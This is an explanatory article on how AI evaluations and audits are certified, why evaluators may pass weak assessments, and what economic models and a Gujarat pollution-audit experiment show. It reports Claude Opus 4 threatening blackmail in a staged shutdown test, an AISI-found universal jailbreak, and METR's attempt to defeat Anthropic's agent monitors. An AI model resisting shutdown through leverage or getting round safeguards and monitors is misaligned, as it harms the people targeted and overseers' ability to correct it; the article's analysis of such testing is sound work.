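# Certification and Integrity in AI Evaluation: Why Weak Assessments Pass and How Evaluators Are Kept Honest

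## What does it mean to certify an AI system, and who checks the checkers?

Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a system, an organisation or a person meets a standard. People who buy a kettle or board an aircraft rely on such statements because they cannot inspect the wiring themselves. AI systems need certification for the same reason, but few of the institutions and procedures for it exist. The companies that build the most capable models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and many invite outsiders to test them as well. Governments and business customers then act on the published results. These tests usually produce a report rather than a certificate, and mostly the readers decide that the model has passed.

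An evaluation is a test or investigation that measures what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. An audit is a check, by someone other than the responsible team, of whether a company's claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. An auditor may run evaluations, but the audit itself produces a judgement rather than a measurement. Certification turns a favourable judgement into a statement for others to rely on. *What is certification?* (2021), from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), gives the international wording as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". (The IAF closed in January 2026 and has a successor.) Accreditation is a formal statement that a certifier or evaluator is competent and impartial enough to do its work. Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary entry that follows the standard ISO/IEC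 17000, adds that the checker must also operate consistently. The standard calls a company's statement about its own conformity a "declaration". According to the companion entry, Gaia-X's *Attestation*, no statement of conformity carries a legal guarantee of its own, whoever issues it.

A company can hold a valid certificate that doesn't address the question a reader cares about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that security auditing under schemes such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 is mature and that some leading AI developers undergo it. Those schemes cover how a company protects its systems and data, not whether its model would help somebody build a weapon.

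### The chain from claim to reliance

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, gives nearly this sentence as its example of a safety claim that an outsider might review. At first the claim rests on the developer's own tests. An outside evaluator then tries the model on expert questions and practical tasks. An accreditor vouches that the evaluator's staff know virology, that its methods measure what they should, and that nobody's pay depends on the result. Finally, a regulator reads the result and allows the model to be sold, or a customer reads it and buys the model. Each party takes something on trust from the one before, and the regulator or customer, who could do none of this testing or vetting alone, takes all of it on trust.

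The testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, shows how the links work in practice. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April, and OpenAI switched off its biological content filter for that week. SecureBio ran its question sets and computer-based tasks, and three of its biologists talked with the model for about 22 hours. SecureBio found that the model knew more than human experts and that its refusals were fairly robust. It did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the refusals, and said it was uncertain on this point, so its finding is much narrower than a claim that the model cannot help such a user.

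The cyber testing failed at a different step. After six hours of expert attack, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the public got a different version of the safeguards from the one AISI had examined, and AISI could not properly test that final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

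The chain had no accreditor at all. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the field set one up, along with an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies and can discipline them. They would have government give final approval to the accreditor's standards, so that the chain of checkers ends with a public authority. A certifier also needs a standard to certify against, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that technical standards for testing frontier capabilities are lacking. The last step in the chain, reading the report, is also a weak check if the report gives little detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard under which developers would disclose what their chemical and biological tests contain, how they ran them, and how the results affected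 their decisions.

### Who does the checking, and on whose money

In a self-assessment, the developer's own staff run the tests. They know the model best and have the fullest access to it, but they work for a company that wants to release it. A paid outside evaluator brings separate judgement but earns income from the company it reviews. An outside body with no financial tie to the developer avoids that pressure, although it may still need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. The term "third party" covers both kinds of outsider, including Underwriters Laboratories, an American product tester that manufacturers pay.

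Among the non-profits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether models could automate AI research, sabotage their developers' work or copy themselves beyond control. Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming. Transluce specialises in evaluations that examine a model's internal workings. Commercial firms offer narrower services, such as Irregular's tests of hacking ability and Gray Swan's attempts to break safeguards. Government institutes, chiefly AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, test some models before release, with the developers' cooperation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists several of these organisations testing the same releases, each for its own class of risk, so "independently tested" often means that different organisations each ran a partial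 test.

Evaluators vary in how financially independent they are of AI companies. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others. It discloses which, and it refuses any funding that depends on the results. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free usage of their models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR calls this a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Funding for the tests themselves can also have links to industry. The virology test that SecureBio ran on GPT-5.5 had support from the AI Safety Fund, with which the industry's own forum works, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. None of this is evidence that a result was skewed. METR's most independent assessments are probably those of two models from the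 Chinese company DeepSeek, which METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks "no company involvement". METR does such work only after release, when a warning can no longer delay the launch.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A false pass is a favourable verdict on a system or organisation that does not meet the standard, and a false fail is an unfavourable verdict on one that does. Testing can never rule out a false pass, because it covers only the situations that somebody thought to try. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on its current flagship model, OpenAI acknowledges that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

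The two errors harm different people. After a false fail, the developer loses weeks or months of sales and pays for repairs the model did not need, while would-be users go without something useful. The developer feels that loss at once and can put a figure on it. The harm from a false pass is uncertain, comes later, and falls mostly on people outside the transaction, such as the owner of a hacked network or, at the extreme, the victims of a weapon. Brundage and colleagues observe that this is true of AI in general, since outsiders bear the risks of systems they have little ability to scrutinise or contest. The developer, who asks for the verdict, therefore has a much stronger reason to fear a false fail than a false pass.

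The risk of reputational damage gives companies a limited incentive to make their products safe. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people after American regulators had let Boeing certify most of the aircraft itself, and the company's reputation suffered badly. In 2008 a Chinese producer sold contaminated infant formula that put thousands of babies in hospital, and Brundage and colleagues describe a distrust of Chinese milk products that lasted at least a decade. That distrust also hurt careful producers, which weakens the deterrent for any single firm. Liability law and insurance can make the firm that caused the harm bear more of the costs.

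The direction of an evaluator's bias also depends on who wants the verdict. A campaign group that commissions a test in the hope of proving a model dangerous would lose almost nothing if the model wrongly failed, and its evaluator would feel pressure to overstate the risk. In frontier AI, the developer usually controls access, so pressure to understate the risk is more common.

### Passing points in two directions

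A developer wants a high score on tests of usefulness, such as writing software, and on tests of safeguards, which might measure the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. On a dangerous-capability test, a low score is reassuring.

SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 includes one test where a high score is worrying and another where it is good. The model scored 52.0% on 322 questions about practical virology, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and higher than any of the human experts scored on their share of the questions. That result would be a selling point for a research laboratory, but it is a warning in a safety assessment. The report also covers a set of 542 prompts, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. A higher score is better on both parts, and a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

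Incentives therefore push refusal rates up and danger scores down, and refusals can themselves lower danger scores. A low danger score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it declined to answer, or that the tester put little effort into elicitation, which is getting a model to perform at its best. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens, but on those it did answer, it scored higher than GPT-5.5. Counting its refusals as wrong answers would have made it appear to lack the knowledge.

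For this reason, evaluators ask for versions without safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of a later OpenAI model in which the version without safeguards set a new record on one misuse task, while the version intended for launch refused the task outright. The record shows what could happen if the safeguards fail, and the refusal shows what an ordinary user will encounter. A developer that published only the refusal would be reporting a true result but omitting the more worrying one.

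Incentives do not dictate results, however. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* rates the model at the company's own Critical threshold for cyber capability, an unwelcome finding that obliged OpenAI to tighten its controls. The overview also reports a favorable result, that Astra is more robust than its predecessor. OpenAI does have some commercial reason to report a high cyber score as well as a low one, because people who defend networks also pay for hacking skill.

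### The distance from established industries

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues compared AI testing with food safety, consumer products, aviation, security testing and accounting. They found that most AI evaluators get the same access as the public. Tests rarely last more than a few weeks and often last only days, while aviation certification takes months. Contracts are confidential and vary from case to case, and the results describe a system that its developer may change the following week. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time in specialised frontier AI evaluation. Product-testing laboratories, by contrast, can be accredited against recognised standards, and the Underwriters Laboratories mark alone appears on 22 billion products a year. Full auditing, as the paper defines it, does not yet exist for frontier AI.

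Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that would carry out AI audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in demand for them. But the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, agrees on the main facts. It calls the field relatively nascent and counts few organisations able to do rigorous work. Brundage and colleagues also don't treat older industries as models in every respect, since auditors failed to prevent the frauds at Enron and Wirecard.

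Their remedy includes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tells a reader how much weight an audit can carry.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can catch | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
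| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the model's workings, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
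| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor trusts the company's claims. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts them. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and assumes the company will cheat wherever it can. Higher levels also guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction error, which is judging a whole company by one part of it. For example, a flagship product may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions goes unexamined.

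The authors estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the upper levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be feasible during 2027 if investment began soon.

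They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1. METR has since gone beyond single models, and in March 2026 it published an attempt to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Much testing still falls short of AAL-1, the lowest level. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra in the late summer of 2026, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, describes 20 as often necessary.

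A high assurance level measures only the confidence behind a conclusion, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues still expect most published findings to be favourable, because the auditor and the company work together and the company can fix faults before publication.

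## Why would an honest evaluator pass a weak assessment?

A run of favourable findings may have an innocent explanation, such as repairs the company made before publication, but it may also come from the evaluator's incentives. An evaluator who fails a client usually loses something soon afterwards, while most of the people a wrongful pass might hurt will never learn that the evaluator had a choice. Economists and psychologists have studied these incentives for decades, mainly in financial auditing, and much of what they describe can happen without anyone lying.

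### What a critical verdict costs

The most direct pressure is the fee. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that American companies hire, pay and can fire the auditors who examine their accounts, although the auditors ostensibly represent other people.

Later fees can matter more to an auditor than the first one. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites research showing that a company is more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Some auditors offer a cheap first audit, a practice known as low-balling, in the hope of earning more from the client later. A large firm should be able to absorb the loss of one client, but studies of firm size have been inconclusive, and a partner whose career depends on one account is vulnerable at a firm of any size. Moore and colleagues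 concede that the evidence linking the hiring and firing of auditors to worse audits is only indirect.

Auditors may also sell the client other services. By 1999, non-audit services brought the major accounting firms 66% of their revenues and 70% of their profits. Researchers still disagree about whether those fees biased the audits. The same question could arise in AI, where Anthropic now uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Consultancies usually have other services to offer a client, which is a potential conflict of interest but not evidence of a skewed result.

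Individual staff have interests of their own. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Some will have come from those companies and may still own shares that they cannot yet sell. Higher pay makes jobs at AI companies more tempting, and Elizabeth Barnes, the founder of METR, has described "skyrocketing" pay there as an obstacle to her own recruiting.

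Launch deadlines affect what an evaluator does with an unclear result. In a test as short as SecureBio's of GPT-6 Astra, an evaluator who sees something odd near the end can either ask for more time, which means delaying a launch on a suspicion, or report that the tests found no clear sign of danger. That report would be true, and most readers would find it reassuring.

Personal ties can also sway an honest evaluator. Frontier AI evaluation is a small field, so many evaluators are likely to know the staff whose work they judge. Moore and colleagues observe that acting ethically can mean disappointing people one works with every day. They cite experiments in which even a superficial tie to one side led people to read ambiguous information in that side's favour. They also cite several studies in which auditors made worse decisions the longer they had worked with a client.

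### Why charging nothing is not enough

METR does not charge for its assessments. It is funded by donations and accepts none from employees of frontier AI companies. That removes most of the financial pressures, but METR still cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, lists companies' willingness to give "the necessary access" among the things METR's future as an auditor depended on. Barnes has written that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing free access to models as an example.

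This dependence has affected how METR works. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this influenced the design of the exercise, which offered participating companies a "silent exit option". Redactions also removed some details that supported METR's main claims, and the published text did not flag every such cut. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, although METR made clear that it was not asking for their approval. These concessions are modest and METR disclosed them itself, but a company that paid a fee might have asked for the same ones.

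Access also comes in levels, so an evaluator can hope to gain more as well as fear losing what it has. Infobae reports that Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic lists independence among its conditions for evaluators, but it also decides which of them move to a higher tier.

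However, METR kept its access to one developer after publishing criticism of its work. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of a report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it has given any evaluator. But Anthropic had publicly committed itself to outside evaluation. A less willing developer might respond to criticism by denying access, which would leave the evaluator with nothing to publish.

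### When leniency pays

A small calculation sets these rewards against the fear of exposure. The figures in this model and the ones after it are illustrations, not estimates. Let B be the future business that an evaluator keeps by passing a weak system, d the probability that somebody later exposes the wrongful pass, and C the cost to the evaluator if that happens. For an evaluator who cares only about money, leniency pays when

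B > d × C

Suppose the evaluator gains $2 million (B) from a wrongful pass and loses $20 million (C) if the pass is exposed. The gain equals the expected loss when the chance of exposure (d) is 10%. At 5%, the expected loss is only $1 million, so the penalty fails to deter the evaluator even though it is ten times the gain.

Exposure takes several steps, and each one lowers d. Suppose a weak system has a 20% chance of causing visible harm. Investigators trace half of these harms to the system, and in half of those cases they establish that the evaluator should have caught the fault. Then d is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%.

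Delay and bankruptcy weaken the penalty. If an evaluator discounts the future at 10% a year, a $20 million penalty that arrives after five years counts as about $12.4 million today, and leniency is profitable whenever d is below 16%. An evaluator also cannot lose more than it owns, so one with $5 million in total would find leniency profitable at any d below 40%.

B can be donor funding instead of a fee. If donors give a non-profit $2 million for a programme that would end without access to one developer's models, the non-profit faces the same calculation as the paid firm.

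### Shopping among honest evaluators

A developer can obtain a false pass even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators work independently and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly passing a certain unsafe system. The chance that all five correctly fail it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one passes it is about 41%. If the developer can commission all five reports and publish only the best, its chance of obtaining a false pass rises from 10% to 41%. With ten evaluators, it would be 65%.

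The reader of the published report cannot see whether the developer shopped around for a pass. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and each evaluator passes every safe system and 10% of unsafe ones. If a single evaluator was chosen in advance, a system that passes has a 91% chance of being safe. If the pass is the best of five independent results, the chance is only 71%, although the two reports may look identical. Shopping helps the developer less when evaluators share methods and blind spots, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If all five always agreed, the error rate would stay at 10%.

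*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models a similar market, the one for credit ratings. In the model, rating agencies can understate risk to attract business, and the companies that issue debt can buy only the most favourable rating. Agencies inflate their ratings more when more investors take them at face value, or when the agencies expect less damage to their reputations. Because issuers can shop for ratings, two agencies with the same rating policy serve investors worse in the model than a single agency would.

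In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) reached a more hopeful result about competition, which in his model can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know. The results probably differ largely because Lizzeri's buyers draw the right conclusion from whatever a certifier leaves out, while some of the investors in the ratings model trust what they read. Competition among AI evaluators would therefore help most if the readers of their reports knew how many evaluators the developer had tried.

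Lizzeri found that, in a range of settings, a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and can still capture much of the value of the trade. Suppose products are worth between $0 and $100, spread evenly, and buyers assume an uncertified product is worthless. If the certificate confirms only that a product is not at the very bottom, certified products are worth $50 on average, and every seller will pay nearly that much for a certificate. If the certifier published exact values instead, sellers would pay only when their product was worth more than the fee. The most profitable fee would again be $50, but only half the sellers would pay it, so the certifier would earn an average of $25 per seller. A certifier can therefore have a commercial reason to set a low bar and report only pass or fail, even if it has no wish to please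 any particular client.

American product labels fit this pattern. Certifiers that only pass or fail a product, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper on certification. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance has met a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives exact figures for energy use and expected cost.

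### Choosing a test that the right number will pass

Someone who can choose the test does not need to hide its results. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) illustrate this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report all his findings, but he chooses the investigation. The one that wins him the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. This leads the judge to convict 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows that only 30% are guilty and understands why the prosecutor chose that investigation.

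The same reasoning applies to a certifier who wants as many approvals as possible. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and a regulator approves a system when it is at least 80% confident of its safety. The certifier passes every safe system and a share q of the unsafe ones. Among the systems that pass, the proportion that are safe is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q)

The share of approved systems that are safe stays at or above 80% as long as q, the share of unsafe systems that pass, is no more than a quarter. The certifier can therefore pass all the safe systems, which are 50% of the total, and a quarter of the unsafe ones, which are another 12.5%. As a result, 62.5% of systems pass, compared with 50% under a perfect test, and one in five approved systems is unsafe.

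Nobody in this example misreports a result. Every system that fails is unsafe, so no developer has grounds for complaint. But at exactly 80% confidence, the regulator is indifferent between approving and refusing a system, so by its own standards it does no better than if it had refused every system untested.

The result depends on the regulator's threshold. If the regulator demanded 90% confidence, the certifier could pass only one in nine unsafe systems, and the overall pass rate would fall to about 56%. If the regulator would approve untested systems anyway, this kind of certifier would have no reason to run a revealing test.

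The argument depends heavily on two assumptions: the sender (the prosecutor or certifier) commits to a test in advance, and the other side sees both its design and its result. Kamenica (2019) notes that this gives the sender more power to commit than other models of communication. But he adds that the outcome is the same if the sender publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which verifiable facts to reveal. That version resembles AI testing, where the developer limits what anyone can learn by setting the number of days and the depth of access. But readers of AI test reports often know little about the test's design. A regulator who thinks a test is stricter than it is will approve systems at a true confidence below 80%, a worse outcome than any in the model.

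### Bias that the auditor does not notice

Few evaluators actually do these calculations. Moore and colleagues (2006) argue that deliberate corruption is the exception. Usually, they argue, pressures build up gradually and slant a professional's conclusions without the professional being aware of it, a process they call moral seduction. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and scrutinize contrary evidence more harshly. Auditors must also justify themselves to clients and bosses whose wishes they already know, which encourages them to find reasons to go along.

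They suggest that an auditor's standards slip gradually, over several years. In the first year, the auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly over the edge, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are covering up together. An AI evaluator who accepts a weak safety argument for one model would face the same difficulty in objecting to a weaker argument for the next.

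The theory also explains why investigators rarely find proof. If the bias is unconscious, there will be no incriminating memo to find. At U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission hearings in 2000, the accounting industry argued that nobody could point to a single audit that consulting work had compromised.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied 139 working auditors from the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's treatment complied. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those hired by the company approved its treatment 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037, meaning that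 a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 27 if the role had no effect).

Eight percentage points is a modest difference, but one sentence on a questionnaire produced it, with no real client and no money at stake. The auditors also had reasons to be careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after auditing Enron, and had just signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". On the other hand, the cases were hypothetical, and the two groups did not differ significantly when they gave their own figures for the accounts. The experiment also did not support the idea that people find it easier to approve somebody else's biased figures than to produce their own, since auditors who worked out their own answer first were no less lenient.

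Two further experiments, each with 112 members of the public, investigated the cause. Participants advised either the buyer or the seller of an invented company, then privately estimated its value. They earned a bonus if their estimate was close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. In the first experiment, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. How advisers were rewarded, whether with a flat fee, a share of the outcome or the chance of future business, made no significant difference. Sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their estimate by $0.89 million, and buyers' advisers thought theirs had lowered it by $0.13 million. Together, these amounts explain only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

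The second varied how well adviser and client knew each other, and this had no significant effect either. Taking a side seems to have been enough to produce the bias. The participants were mostly young adults in a short role-play, so the findings may not fully apply to professionals. If they do, replacing a contingent fee with a flat fee or no fee would leave some of the bias in place.

### When reputation keeps evaluators honest

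Accounting firms reply that clients pay for an auditor's signature because investors trust it, so a firm that signs too readily destroys the trust its business depends on. On this argument, C in the first model is enormous because it includes all the firm's future business with every client.

The argument holds only if users find out fairly soon whether a verdict was right, can trace a mistake to the evaluator who made it, and can turn to another evaluator. It also helps if the evaluator has many clients, so that no single one is worth risking its credibility for. Some AI testing comes close to meeting these conditions. For example, if an evaluator vouches for a chatbot's safeguards and hobbyists break them within a week of release, everybody can see the error. METR may be well placed too, since a non-profit that sells nothing has little to offer its donors except credibility.

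Evaluators get much weaker feedback when harms are rare. If an evaluator wrongly passes ten unsafe systems, each with a 2% chance of causing a visible accident, the chance that none of them causes one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Most evaluators this careless would therefore have no accidents on their records, and nobody could distinguish them from good evaluators from their records alone.

Attribution is also difficult because several evaluators may have tested the same model, each for a different risk, and the developer may have changed the model or its safeguards afterwards. Secrecy also makes an evaluator's reasoning harder to check. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI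 development amid slowdown calls*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

Arthur Andersen's history shows that even a penalty that destroys a firm may not deter bad audits. Before Enron failed, another Andersen client, Waste Management, had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide the true figures. Andersen also had an internal group to hold its auditors to the highest standards, but its most senior managers overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. According to the 2006 article, such failures happen because a partner who confronts a client loses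 income and standing at once, while the disgrace from staying silent is uncertain and years away, and because the firm's long-term interest differs from the partner's.

Evaluators also have a reputation among the developers who choose them. A reputation for strictness reassures the public but may put off the next client. Where readers cannot judge the quality of an evaluation, the developers' opinion is likely to matter more. Bolton and colleagues list trusting investors among the three sources of conflict in their model because people who take a rating at face value do not punish a bad one.

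### Rewards for raising the alarm

Pressure can also push evaluators towards alarm. Journalists report the test in which a model tried to blackmail somebody and ignore the one in which nothing happened. Donors who fear AI may give more after a frightening result. The sums can be large. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that this non-profit, which researches AI progress, received a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Nothing on record suggests that the grant depended on any finding, or that METR has given approval in return for free access, but both the grant and the access are reasons to look closely at the evaluators' work.

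The clearest dispute concerns tests for scheming, in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will deceive or disobey. In July 2025, Britain's AISI criticised many of these studies for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and drawing exaggerated conclusions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. AISI compared them to 1970s research in which scientists, excited by the idea of talking to apes, misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, went further and called the method "effectively designed to grab headlines".

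His main example was an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Much of the press coverage left out that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the milder options one by one. If a model tried to appeal to the chief executive, for instance, they added a line saying he was on a plane. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that he wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risks.

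That is a reasonable aim for a test of what a model can do when cornered, just as engineers load a bridge until it breaks. But the result is weak evidence of how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use, and headlines or funding appeals that treat it as strong evidence are misleading. The study also came from a developer, so concern about alarmist bias should extend beyond campaigners and the charities that fund them. A finding of rapid progress may even benefit a company commercially. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR reported that the company's development had sped up.

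Unconscious bias can make an evaluator too strict as well as too lenient. In the experiment with the Big Four auditors, nobody knew the right answers, so the group working for the investor may have been too strict rather than the other group too lenient. The later experiments had a benchmark, and the two sets of advisers missed it in opposite directions, each favouring its own client. An evaluator whose colleagues and donors expect danger has taken a side, much like one who shares an office with the developer.

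A false alarm is more likely to be caught than a false reassurance, though. A developer named in an alarming report has the data, the staff and the motive to rebut it, often within days. When an evaluator wrongly reassures the public about a system, the developer is still best able to expose the mistake but profits from it. Vague warnings about future systems are also hard to rebut, because there is no test to rerun. An evaluator who wanted attention at little risk would be safer making those than making a false claim about a product already on sale.

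## What happens when the party being checked chooses and pays the checker?

Researchers can find out how common false reassurances are only by repeating the evaluator's work independently, and they have rarely had the chance. One exception was in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists could measure the same chimneys and drains that paid auditors had just measured.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

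In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water readings, and reported to the factory and the board. As safeguards, the court required auditors to hold relevant degrees and renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allowed the board to decertify auditors who filed false reports.

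Even so, the board, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the results were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, but auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200, and factories that disclosed a price had paid about $480 on average. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They took all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly assigned 233 to new rules and 240 to stay under the old ones. The new rules made four changes at once.

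| Change | How it worked | Why it would probably be weak alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result | If the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, auditors would still skip the work |
| Central payment | Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a common pool, whatever they reported | Plants could still shop for a lenient auditor |
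| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and typically ten days later | An auditor with a reputation for leniency would still win more clients |
| Accuracy pay (second year only) | The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700 | Nobody could measure accuracy without the back-checks |

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of plants still under the old rules. The auditors of those plants had no warning, so their reports show how the ordinary system worked. The back-checkers found 56% of readings within the legal limits. The auditors had reported a figure 29 percentage points higher, so more than a quarter of all readings were false passes.

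The pattern was clearest for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. Auditors placed 73% of the plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, while the back-checkers found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. If plants had clustered there because they saved money by cleaning up only as far as the law required, the back-check readings would have shown the same cluster. Auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the back-checkers found, perhaps because writing down a number slightly under the limit was cheaper than taking a sample.

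Under the new rules, the rate of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit for particles, when the true share was 14%.

Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when auditing under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This comparison cannot rule out that the plants had become cleaner or dirtier. When the researchers adjusted for each plant's true pollution, using a much smaller sample, the difference within firms was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

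The factories also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. The size of the estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

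However, the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, because the dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. It did so in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

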